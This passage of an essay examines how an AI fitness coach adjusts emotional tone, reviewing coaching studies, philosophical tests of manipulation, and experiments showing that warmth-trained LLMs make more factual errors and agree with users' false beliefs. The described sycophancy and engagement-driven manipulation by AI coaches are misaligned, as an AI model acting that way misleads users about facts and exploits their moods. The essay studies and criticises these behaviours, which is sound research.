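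There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The share of fitted messages ranged only from 40% to 57%. The average participant saw 26 messages, so the people at the two extremes differed by about four fitted messages. Fitted messages made no difference individually, so four more seem unlikely to noticeably improve someone's opinion of the whole batch. The shares were also not random. They depended on which versions of the system called for a message, so some unmeasured feature of the people or their week could have affected both the shares and the ratings. Participants also rated everything in one sitting, which leaves little time for rapport to build. The results for unpleasant feelings are weaker still, because over 70% of participants gave these the lowest possible rating whatever they received.

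The finding about single messages is therefore the more reliable of the two, and it gives a developer little reason to collect personality scores. The paper also cites an experiment in which a chatbot that mirrored its users' language but had no coherent character of its own did worse than one that never adapted.

But if rapport does build up over months, it would raise a difficult question about consent, which the paper acknowledges. Maya could find nothing unusual in any single message, even though the messages together made her think better of the coach. An explanation of why she received today's message would not tell her about that cumulative effect. Testing for it would require a long trial in which researchers randomly assign how many fitted messages each person gets.

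### Support and cheerleading

A supportive tone seems to help people talk. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that runs the opening session of an established exercise-coaching programme. Each of the 16 participants talked to it once. The researchers describe its positive, supportive tone as their strongest finding. Participants said they felt safe and did not feel judged. One had stopped seeing a doctor whose comments about their weight felt threatening, and said the chatbot "doesn't feel threatening at all". Another found the praise excessive and said, "But we've been affirmed quite a few times."

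In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people in a weight-loss programme to rate messages by a human coach and by ChatGPT, without telling them that an AI had written any. These participants, too, found ChatGPT's first messages impersonal and rather negative. They rated 66% of them at least somewhat helpful, compared with 89% of the coach's. The researchers then told the model to be "very encouraging and empathetic" with "touches of humor", and gave it more detailed instructions about format. Participants rated 82% of the messages written with the new prompt at least somewhat helpful.

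This is the clearest evidence here that changing the tone improves ratings. The two rounds appear to have involved different people, but both groups rated the human coach's unchanged messages about equally, so the second group was probably not just more generous. The format instructions may account for part of the improvement. The human coach's messages were still rated slightly higher, and the difference was statistically significant, although the AI messages are described as "just as helpful" in the paper's discussion.

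Some participants felt that messages of either kind could become "cheerleading" and wanted more of a push, with candid remarks about what to improve. ChatGPT often told people what to do, which some found bossy. The human coach offered guesses about what might explain the week's numbers, which one reader found "respectful of my competence and self-awareness". Huang and colleagues suggest a slider running from assertive to encouraging, which would help people who want a push. But neither that slider nor one for positivity or expressiveness would produce the human coach's tone, which was both encouraging and tentative.

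A model told to be motivational may not seem more encouraging. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, had 31 people discuss a sleep, fitness or everyday problem with each of five AI coaches built on the same Google model. One coach mainly gave advice, two mainly asked questions, and two combined questions with suggestions. In each of these pairs, one coach had a basic prompt and the other had an "expert" prompt that put more emphasis on motivation and exploring the user's goals.

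About 68% of participants ranked one of the combined coaches first. The expert coach that mainly asked questions did worst, with only 3% placing it in their top two. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that people dislike a motivational tone without much useful advice. The number of questions may also have contributed, since participants cut short more than half of their conversations with the two coaches that mainly asked questions. The combined coaches make a fairer comparison. For encouragement, 61% of participants put the one with the basic prompt in their top two, compared with 42% for the one with the expert prompt. One participant found the basic coach less warm but wrote, "I appreciated that it was more direct."

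How much emotion a reply should express also depends on the event it responds to. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) showed 51 people three replies to each of twelve situations, from a dream job offer to a death. One reply was factual, one briefly sympathetic and one deeply emotional, and the researchers kept their length and amount of advice similar. The study tested chatbot replies to life events rather than coaching messages, but it comes closer than the other studies to isolating expressiveness.

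Participants rated the factual style 4.96 on average, compared with 7.98 for the moderate style and 7.96 for the deep style. Opinions varied far more about the deep style than the moderate one, with standard deviations of 2.18 and 1.32. People tended to choose strong emotion for good news, such as a promotion, and moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes, which is probably the closest of the twelve situations to Maya's missed runs. These preferences are tentative because, although the situation had a significant effect overall, no two situations differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

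The researchers recommend moderate emotion as a default and argue that a chatbot should adapt to what is happening to users rather than to who they are. This fits the slider experiment, in which many people wanted a different tone for a failure than for a habit, and the finding that people liked messages written for their personality no better. But gender was the only personal characteristic the researchers tested, so their results are weak evidence about other differences between people.

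The study also suggests that a stated preference may not last. Participants named their preferred level of emotion before and after reading the examples, and 23 of the 51 changed their answer within about an hour. Fourteen moved towards more emotion, and nine moved from deep to moderate, often because the deep replies felt exaggerated or artificial. If Maya picks a tone when she installs the app, she may change her mind after the first few messages.

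### Learning how the messages were made

Readers often cannot tell from the text alone that an AI wrote a coaching message. After rating the weight-loss messages, participants in Huang and colleagues' study tried to identify the ones ChatGPT wrote. They mistook half of those written with the improved prompt for the human coach's work.

Hofer and colleagues tested whether people ranked coaching messages differently after learning how they were produced. The nine interviewees ranked ten messages they had received, two from each method. The researchers then explained all five methods and asked for a new ranking. Messages from the LLM without access to the user's history fell from an average rank of 3.49 to 4.12, where 1 is best. Templates picked by the bandit improved from 7.23 to 6.64. All the LLM messages still ranked far ahead of all the templates. These averages are rough because some rankings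 were probably incomplete. Complete rankings of ten messages must average 5.5, but these averaged about 4.9 before the explanation and 4.8 after it.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the rankings. One trusted "the learning system" more than "just normal AI", assuming that its training data was more relevant. Another thought the messages based on past conversations had "the most potential" and would have improved in a longer study. The messages themselves had not changed, so participants were partly judging the description of the technology. A company could exploit this by telling Maya that her coach "learns what works for you", which sounds better than "repeats what you rated highly". Hofer and colleagues still regard transparency as ethically essential, and want designers to word such explanations carefully.

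Some participants were more open because they knew they were writing to a machine. Several shared worries they would not have taken to friends, because a computer would not judge them or be burdened by them. This openness may be a benefit of AI coaching, but it also gives the software personal details it could use to infer when someone is anxious, lonely or easily swayed.

ConsumerAffairs' *Your next fitness coach could be AI* describes a larger study by researchers at the University of Michigan and Pennsylvania State University, in which 630 adults aged 40 and over judged 80 AI-written messages about exercise. Most found the messages appropriate and well written, but their reactions depended on their attitudes to AI and on whether the researchers told them that an AI was the author. Allyson Tabaczynski, one of the researchers, called the pattern "a little counterintuitive" and suggested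 that people who like AI may also know more about its biases and limitations. Her explanation would make sense if those people judged the messages more harshly, but the article does not give the direction or size of the effect.

### From helpful messages to changed behaviour

Of these studies, only the Moodbuster test recorded people's daily behavior, and it recorded only their use of the app. The others collected opinions. Hofer and colleagues collected helpfulness ratings, along with a motivation questionnaire at the start and end. Every participant received all five kinds of message, so a change in motivation over the month could not be traced to any one kind. The personality study used imagined messages about moments that had already passed, so they could not have changed what anyone did.

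Two of the teams had access to behavioural data. Huang and colleagues recruited their raters from a year-long weight-loss trial but chose not to relate the ratings to weight. The messages were about a hypothetical person's week. Jörke and colleagues gave their chatbot, GPTCoach, three months of each user's activity data from before the session. They limited the study to one supervised conversation for safety, and say it therefore cannot show whether GPTCoach produces lasting change.

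Earlier research suggests that coaching messages in general can help. Jörke and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which chatbots had a small to moderate effect on physical activity. Huang and colleagues cite another in which tailored health texts worked better than untailored ones, though they report that automated messages alone typically produce a weight loss of only 1 to 2%. "Tailored" in such research can mean anything from using someone's name to analysing their calorie records, so the benefit may not come from adjusting tone.

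Ratings could also rise because users come to depend on the coach. Some of GPTCoach's users wanted a strict trainer on days when they needed a push and an empathetic counsellor when they felt low, and they disagreed about whether the user or the software should choose. Jörke and colleagues think these characters could keep people engaged and strengthen their emotional connection with the coach. But they doubt designers should encourage this connection, because users might come to rely on the coach instead of gaining confidence in their own ability to change. Researchers who measured only star ratings or time in the app would count that dependence as success. To detect it, they would have to take the coach away and see whether people still went running.

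## When choosing a tone for someone becomes manipulation

People may keep using an AI coach that no longer helps them run because they like it, or because its makers have manipulated them. Ratings and running records can't show which explanation is right, because manipulation depends on how an influence works as well as on its results. Philosophers have proposed several tests for manipulation, and the same method of adjusting tone can pass one test and fail another.

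The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has tried giving her reasons and won't use force. The ten tactics left to him include three that a coaching app could use through tone alone: charming her, making her feel guilty, and putting her in an emotional state that makes his option look better than it is.

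### Four versions of one app

Suppose Maya's app comes in four versions. In the slider version, she sets the positivity of her messages with a visible control. In the silent version, software infers from her evening entries that her mood is low and makes the next message more positive without telling her, but keeps the facts. In the engagement version, an algorithm tries different tones and keeps whichever makes her use the app most. In the blindfold version, Maya asks for a tone that spares her unwelcome facts, and the coach stops mentioning that she is falling behind.

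### Influence she can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. The person is unaware of the influence, or can't easily become aware of it because the influencer has undermined assumptions that are usually reliable. Manipulators typically exploit a weakness, and manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets an individual's weakness. But influence can be manipulative without exploiting a weakness, as long as it is intentionally hidden.

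They illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade fine martinis in front of this person, who knows what they are doing and gives in. Other friends, who know that the person worries about gaining weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol. The person reads them and stays sober, which was the better choice by the person's own standards. On this account, only the friends who posted the articles are manipulators.

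The test for manipulation doesn't depend on the aim, so good intentions don't excuse adjusting the tone silently. Maya mistakes the bright message for her coach's view of her week, when it is a response to her mood. If it gets her out running, it has influenced her in a way she didn't know about. Susser and colleagues' clearest real case has a similar structure, though its aim was far worse than cheering up a runner. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering this.

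How much would a developer have to reveal? Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of "nudges", has objected that "hidden" is too hard to define. If a government prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because anyone can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

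By this reasoning, the slider version passes even if Maya never sees the prompt behind it. In the system that Fang and colleagues built, an unseen instruction presented every failure in a more positive light, but people expect a coach to do that. The engagement version fails because Maya assumes that the coach's warmth is meant to help her run. The blindfold version passes as long as she remembers what she asked for. The verdict on the silent version could change if everyone came to expect AI coaches to respond to mood, because brightening a message without saying so would then no longer violate a reliable assumption.

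The best-known counterexample is the open guilt trip. In a case devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. None of this pressure is hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that it is coercion if Janice can't resist it, and that if she can, she has merely acted on a bad reason. This is hard to accept, because coercion is a strong word for a father's complaints and most people would call him manipulative.

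Susser and colleagues apply their view consistently. Uber has sent messages to drivers who were trying to log off, urging them to keep working. They conclude that this was not manipulative because it was neither hidden nor closely targeted, though they would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to drivers' unpaid bills. By the same standard, a coach that openly sulked whenever Maya skipped a run would not be manipulative, nor would a companion app that openly pleaded with its users not to leave.

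The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) objects in *(Online) manipulation* that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the customer notices. His guilt would then depend on how alert the customer is, and the obvious remedy would be to train customers to be more alert. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. The silent version could be a manipulative practice even if Maya saw through it.

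### Too little room for thought

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to reflect and deliberate. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising clearly manipulative and a sign warning of deer on the road clearly not. Sunstein includes "sufficiently" because the definition would otherwise cover a good friend who describes an option "with a cheerful voice".

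The silent version is therefore barely manipulative, if at all. Maya still learns from the message that she missed three runs and what will happen if she misses more, and she can think about that in any mood. If the developers had only wanted to cheer her up, there would be no manipulation. Sunstein compares this to taking someone to lunch to improve their mood, without trying to influence their choices. A coaching message is rarely that innocent, because its purpose is to get her to run.

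The blindfold version does worse here than on the test of hiddenness, because Maya can't weigh a risk that her coach never mentions. Under this definition, the engagement version would be objectionable if the algorithm settled on an anxious, pleading tone because people returned to it most often, but not if they returned most often to a calm, informative one. Sunstein also considers the ethical objection stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the attempt to bypass thought succeeds. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), his first example of what AI and algorithms make possible is manipulating people into spending hours on social media.

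The difficulty is deciding how much reflection is sufficient. Susser and colleagues argue that this is a question about values, and that it leads Sunstein into a contradiction. He thinks that police may manipulate a kidnapper. But if they are right to do so, they have presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they should, so they haven't manipulated him. Sunstein had already addressed this in a footnote to his 2015 draft, where he says that "sufficiently" refers to the degree of reflection, and that whether falling short is justifiable is a separate question. This removes the contradiction, but the threshold is still unclear.

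Klenk's objection that many acceptable influences don't aim at reflection matters more for tone. A friend who shouts "Go on!" from the side of the track gives a runner nothing to deliberate about. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a summary of his later book, Sunstein describes manipulation as "trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation". That definition would exclude the friend's shout. It would also exclude much tone tuning, because a message can sound brighter without tricking anyone if the facts are still there.

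### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three "psychological levers", each with an ideal setting. At these settings, people attend to true and relevant beliefs, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and have emotions that suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In his view, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

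In one of Noggle's examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack brings up Jill's fear of losing her job because she will be easier to bully into visiting his family if she is anxious. Her fear may be entirely reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Noggle sees nothing manipulative in using the same technique to move someone in the right direction, as when a friend vividly describes starving children so that you give their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this "non-rational counselling".

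On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own idea of what the other person should believe, want or feel. Noggle models this on lying, which means saying what you yourself believe to be false. The same message in the silent version could therefore be counselling or manipulation. Maya has written that she feels useless after missing three runs. If the developers think this reaction is much too harsh, making the message more cheerful moves her towards a feeling they consider more fitting. If they think she should be worried, but make it more cheerful because worried people close the app, they are manipulating her.

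The blindfold version probably counts as manipulation, because Noggle's definition includes deliberately leaving out relevant information, and the warning is still relevant despite Maya's request. But a developer who sincerely believed the warning would only distract her would not count as manipulating her.

This emphasis on sincerity is awkward because it implies that a company convinced that relentless cheerfulness is good for everybody could not manipulate Maya with it. The philosopher Gillian Brock raised with Noggle the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but honestly believes in it. Noggle accepts that such a person isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying if they believe it. He adds that sincere influence can still be wrong, and that a sincere racist who stirs up fear may do worse than a manipulator.

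Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives counterexamples to the view that manipulation always leads people astray. A terrible cook threatens to hurt himself if his wife doesn't eat his food. This seems manipulative, but it needn't give her a false belief or a misplaced feeling. A politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, and the voters believe the right thing for good reasons.

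The engagement version resembles the politician's campaign. Its developers only want Maya to come back tomorrow, so they needn't want her to feel anything inappropriate. By Noggle's 1996 test, this is not manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he broadened the account in 2025 to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. The broader account would cover nagging and sulking, but it would cover the engagement version only if the chosen tone led Maya into a mistake, such as chatting to her coach when she had meant to run.

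### Not caring whether she sees the reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In *(Online) manipulation*, he gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. First, the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method. Second, the manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed none.

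He applies this to Headspace, a meditation app that sends notifications called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have chosen these if they had not shown users any reasons to be mindful? If the designers only wanted people to use the app more, the notifications are manipulative. (The article prints "no" as the incriminating answer, but by its own definition it must be "yes".)

The engagement version fails because the algorithm would have chosen whatever tone kept Maya in the app longest, even if it obscured every reason to go running. The silent version passes if the developers brighten messages because discouraged people find it hard to see why a 20-minute run is still worthwhile, but fails if they do so only because bright messages get results. In the blindfold version, Maya has banned the warning that is her best reason to run tomorrow, so developers who grant her request will probably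 fail too. Even adding a slider could be careless if the company did it because customers like sliders and never asked whether the most cheerful setting obscured the advice.

This test works better for algorithms than the others do. Susser and colleagues, Sunstein and Noggle all tie manipulation to someone's intentions, but in the engagement version perhaps nobody intended any particular tone. The engineers could truthfully say that they never chose guilt and that it just performed best in the trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to treat such systems. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that algorithms can't manipulate, or that they do so only in a looser sense. One could also attribute the manipulation to a lack of care in the system or its designers. On that last view, engineers who say they never chose guilt come close to admitting fault.

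Klenk also suspected in 2021 that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. An LLM coach can now explain quite well why Maya should run tomorrow, but what its developers reward it for matters more.

Critics usually object that the test is too broad. Klenk accepts that it makes many commercial exchanges manipulative, since sellers rarely try to reveal buyers' reasons to them, and he thinks parents often manipulate young children permissibly. For him, calling something manipulative leaves open whether it is wrong. This position is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a weaker accusation. If Maya learned that her app was manipulative in the same sense as a shop that plays pleasant music, she still wouldn't know whether to delete it.

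### Where the tests disagree

| Version | Is it hidden? | Does it leave too little room for reflection? | Is it meant to lead her astray? | Is it careless about her reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | No | Hardly | No | Usually not |
| Silent | Yes, unless people expect it | Hardly, if the facts stay in | Only if the developers think her gloom is justified | Depends why they brighten the message |
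| Engagement | Yes | Depends on the tone that wins | Not by the 1996 test | Yes |
| Blindfold | No, while she remembers asking | Yes | Yes, if they think she needs the warning | Probably |

Only the slider version is more or less free of manipulation under all the accounts. They disagree about the other three versions, partly because they are based on different criteria. Susser and colleagues focus on what Maya could know, Sunstein on how much thinking the message allows, and Noggle and Klenk on the people who designed it.

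These accounts differ on whether disclosure is an adequate safeguard. Suppose the company behind the engagement version adds an honest notice that Maya is sure to read: "Your coach uses the tone that keeps you coming back." For Susser and colleagues, the notice would largely end the manipulation, because she could take the company's aim into account. On Klenk's test it would make no difference, because the company would still not care whether she saw her reasons for running. Sunstein holds that consent can justify manipulation but transparency alone cannot, so for him the notice would matter only if Maya then consented.

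Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Barnhill recommends identifying what bothers people about an influence and asking whether that feature is a problem. Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation that would need only an approximate definition. Barnhill's approach seems sensible for tone tuning. The engagement version is the hardest to defend, because it serves a hidden purpose that Maya doesn't share and would put that purpose ahead of her own reasons. The problem with the blindfold version is the missing facts, whether or not it counts as manipulation. The silent version is harder to judge. Another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but thinks it a harmless "social lubricant" that people could hardly do without.

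### Feelings can fit the facts

A defender of tone tuning can argue that appealing to emotion isn't in itself manipulative, because an emotion can fit a situation or fail to fit it. In Noggle's account, fear is appropriate for someone who wants something and thinks it unlikely. It also directs attention to what matters, such as an approaching tornado. Maya wants to run the race and will soon have too little time to get ready, so some worry would be appropriate. A message that made her slightly anxious could give her a more accurate picture than one that left her feeling fine. A message that made her hopeful could also be accurate, since she still has time.

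Some appeals to emotion are acceptable. A test that condemned all of them would wrongly condemn vivid campaigns against texting while driving and requests to imagine oneself in another person's place. But these examples don't establish which other appeals are acceptable.

Whether adjusting tone is manipulative depends on what the software responds to. Whether a feeling is appropriate depends on the situation, but most of the systems described so far adjust tone to the person's mood, ratings or personality. Moodbuster, for example, could praise users' progress without checking it. Unless a system also checks the facts, a tone chosen this way will suit them only by luck.

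Reasonable people also disagree about which feeling suits a situation. Noggle's examples are whether it calls for anger or mere annoyance, and for shame or mere regret. Three missed runs could reasonably prompt concern, sympathy or renewed determination, and an honest coach might express any of them. Maya's preferences can therefore harmlessly decide among tones that all suit the facts. Delight at her progress would not suit the facts, even if she rated that tone highly.

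Defenders can also point out that every message has some tone, so a developer can't be at fault merely for choosing one. People have defended nudges in the same way, arguing that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival off the train. Maya's coach has to use some tone, but its developers still need a good reason for choosing one that works on her when she is low.

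The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter rule. His ideal conditions for democratic persuasion forbid appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. If today's AI systems have no feelings, an AI coach that told Maya it was proud of her would always break this rule. But a human coach who hid frustration from the team would break it too, and few people would call that manipulation, so the rule is probably too strict for coaching.

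### Hiring a strict coach

People sometimes ask others to push them. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. He compares the man to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, and Sunstein reads such cases as people deciding, on reflection, to get help controlling their automatic thinking. Their consent addresses the worry that manipulation violates their autonomy. If people are usually the best judges of their own good, it also addresses the worry that manipulation will make them worse off. By the same logic, if Maya chooses a stern coach because she knows she makes excuses, she is responsible for the sternness.

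The comparison with Ulysses only partly fits a slider, because he could not untie himself from the mast, whereas Maya can turn the sternness down on the very evening she needs it. Her setting expresses a preference but hardly binds her. An app could bind her more firmly by locking the setting for a month, but that would also trap her if she had misjudged how much sternness she could bear.

It also matters what state of mind Maya is in when she sets the rule. A strict coach holds her to the training she planned when she would rather stay on the sofa. But a ban on bad news that she sets on a Sunday, when she feels useless, may keep her from hearing something on a calm Wednesday that she could use to change her plan. Some bans are still wise. A runner who knows from experience that forecasts make her give up might reasonably ask to hear none until the last fortnight. Her request is closer to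 Ulysses's because she makes it with a clear head and sets an end date.

Consent also has limits. Everyone expects some manipulation in advertising, but Sunstein says it would be "extravagant" to claim that people have consented to every form of it. Maya's request for a stern voice doesn't give the company permission to work out when she is most prone to guilt. And while Ulysses's crew needed to stay off the rocks as much as he did, a company may profit from Maya's subscription whether or not she runs.

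Developers of the silent version might say that they too are only helping Maya do what she has already decided to do. In a parallel case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well be justified, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo explains that this is because Irving cares about her happiness but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own goals. This objection is weaker when the person asked for the help, but Maya never did in the silent version.

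Could a coach know Maya well enough to make asking her unnecessary? Sunstein grants that if welfare is all that matters, people should welcome a manipulator who is perfectly benevolent and never makes mistakes. His main objection is that real manipulators rarely know enough about other people's situations, tastes and values, and often have aims of their own. Months of Maya's diary entries and heart-rate data partly solve an app's knowledge problem, but they don't make the app any more benevolent.

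### Preferences the coach helped to form

Both the slider and the strict coach rely on Maya's preferences as a standard that the app hasn't shaped. Kirk and colleagues question this in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, where "socioaffective alignment" means how well an AI system behaves within a relationship in which it and the user influence each other, so that the user's preferences change. If Maya has come to like a cheerful coach because she has had one for months, her liking it is poor evidence that the coach was right for her.

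A toy calculation shows the problem. Suppose that each day her preferred positivity p, on a scale from −3 to +3, moves a tenth of the way towards the tone she hears, a:

p<sub>tomorrow</sub> = p<sub>today</sub> + 0.1 × (a − p<sub>today</sub>).

Her preference starts at 0. If the coach always speaks at +3, she prefers about +2.9 after 30 days. If it always speaks at −1, she ends up preferring about −1. She is equally happy in both cases, so either company could cite her satisfaction as proof that it had found the right tone. Real preferences are surely harder to change, and people get tired of things as well as used to them. But preferences about emotional tone do seem to change. Nearly half the people who compared factual and emotional replies changed theirs within about an hour.

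The natural reply is that all preferences form under some influence. Susser and colleagues agree. They call the person whom nobody has influenced a fiction, and they describe an autonomous person as "part author" of their own life, a phrase they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A good human coach also changes people's preferences. A beginner who hates criticism may learn to value it, and few people would think this later preference counts for less because a coach encouraged it.

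So Maya's current preference can still count even though the coach influenced it. It matters how she came to have it, and whether she would keep it if she understood that process and had tried the alternatives. The beginner could probably explain how criticism has helped her running. If Maya had never heard another coach and could say only that the cheerful one feels nice, her preference would deserve less weight.

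Even these checks don't settle the matter. The coach didn't influence the setting Maya chose on her first day, but she chose it without knowing what months of that tone would be like. After a year her choice would be better informed, but the coach would have helped to shape it, along with her considered approval of the whole arrangement. Kirk and colleagues therefore look beyond preferences to basic psychological needs, such as autonomy. Besides Maya's satisfaction, the developers could check, for example, whether she can now get herself out for a run without a message. But they would be deciding which needs count, and Maya might reasonably want a say in that.

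## Experiments on whether a warmer tone makes AI less accurate and more flattering

When the silent version of Maya's app brightens her messages because she feels low, it may also leave out facts, since the same words convey both the tone and the facts. This version seemed fairly harmless only as long as the messages kept the facts.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five LLMs to sound warmer and counted how many more mistakes the models made. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

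### Warmer replies, more mistakes

For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. In the prompt, which is printed in the preprint, they asked for empathy, reassurance and the relaxed manner of a trusted friend, and told GPT-4o to preserve "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change". They compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals to check that it had.

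They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies, meaning they trained the models further on these examples. Four were open models of different sizes (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b), and the fifth was GPT-4o itself. To measure warmth, they used a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

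Each original model and its warm counterpart answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the subject. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. Coughing can't stop a heart attack, but in an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, a warm model replied to a question about whether it can by saying "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

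The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, and others stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds widened the gap between the warm and original models.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for the AI | 5.2 |
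| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. The paper's abstract says errors increased by 10 to 30 points, which overstates the average effect on a plain question.

Sadness and false beliefs are both common when people fall behind on a goal. If Maya writes, "I feel useless, and I don't think another week off will matter," she is asking for comfort and is also wrong about her training. A coach that comforts her by agreeing that another week off won't matter makes the same kind of mistake as the warm models.

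### The comparison with cold models

Retraining for any purpose can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for explanations other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

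The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, but retraining on these conversations didn't have to make a model less accurate.

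### Why telling the model to keep the facts isn't enough

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes, neither of which they tested. The first is that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm language may often appear alongside agreement and evasion in the human writing from which LLMs learn. The second is that the people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. In either case, a model would learn to associate warmth with agreement, so training it to be warmer would also make it agree more.

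The instruction to preserve the facts applied only while GPT-4o was rewording finished answers into training examples. The retrained models later answered new questions from scratch, in the style they had learned. Even if every training example was accurate, the examples taught the models how to sound and did not penalise them for getting a different question wrong.

A coaching prompt that asks for warmth and accuracy has a similar weakness. It makes an accurate message more likely but doesn't guarantee one. An LLM also writes a reply one piece at a time, and each piece influences the next. If a reply to Maya begins "You're so right to rest," a warning about the race no longer follows naturally, and the model may leave it out.

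### A reply that blames the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the retraining data largely caused the declines that have been blamed on warmth. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset at about ten times its original size and used it to retrain three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each model on warm replies and another on ChatGPT's original replies, with their tone unchanged.

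The copies trained on the original replies often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% after training on either kind of reply. A DeepSeek model lost 27 points in mathematics after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between the long, varied chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

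This weakens the case against warmth, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little or no accuracy. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues used more data and mostly smaller models. An LLM had also reworded the warm and cold replies but not the unchanged ones, and the rewording might have improved replies in other ways.

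Their second experiment is less favourable to warmth. They retrained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and most of the losses shrank. But scores still fell on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. After training on uniformly warm replies, the three models' scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. Other copies were trained to be direct for mathematics, firm when correcting a user, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. These scored 42%, 51% and 62%, all higher than the uniformly warm copies. This experiment had no version with an unchanged tone, so it can't show how much of the decline came from warmth. It does suggest that being warm about everything is worse than being warm only where it suits the subject.

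Matching tone to subject would be difficult in coaching, because a single message often contains several subjects. Maya's note about feeling useless and taking another week off needs a reply that is both warm and firm. Shi and colleagues assigned one tone to each source of training examples, but acknowledge that real messages are more mixed.

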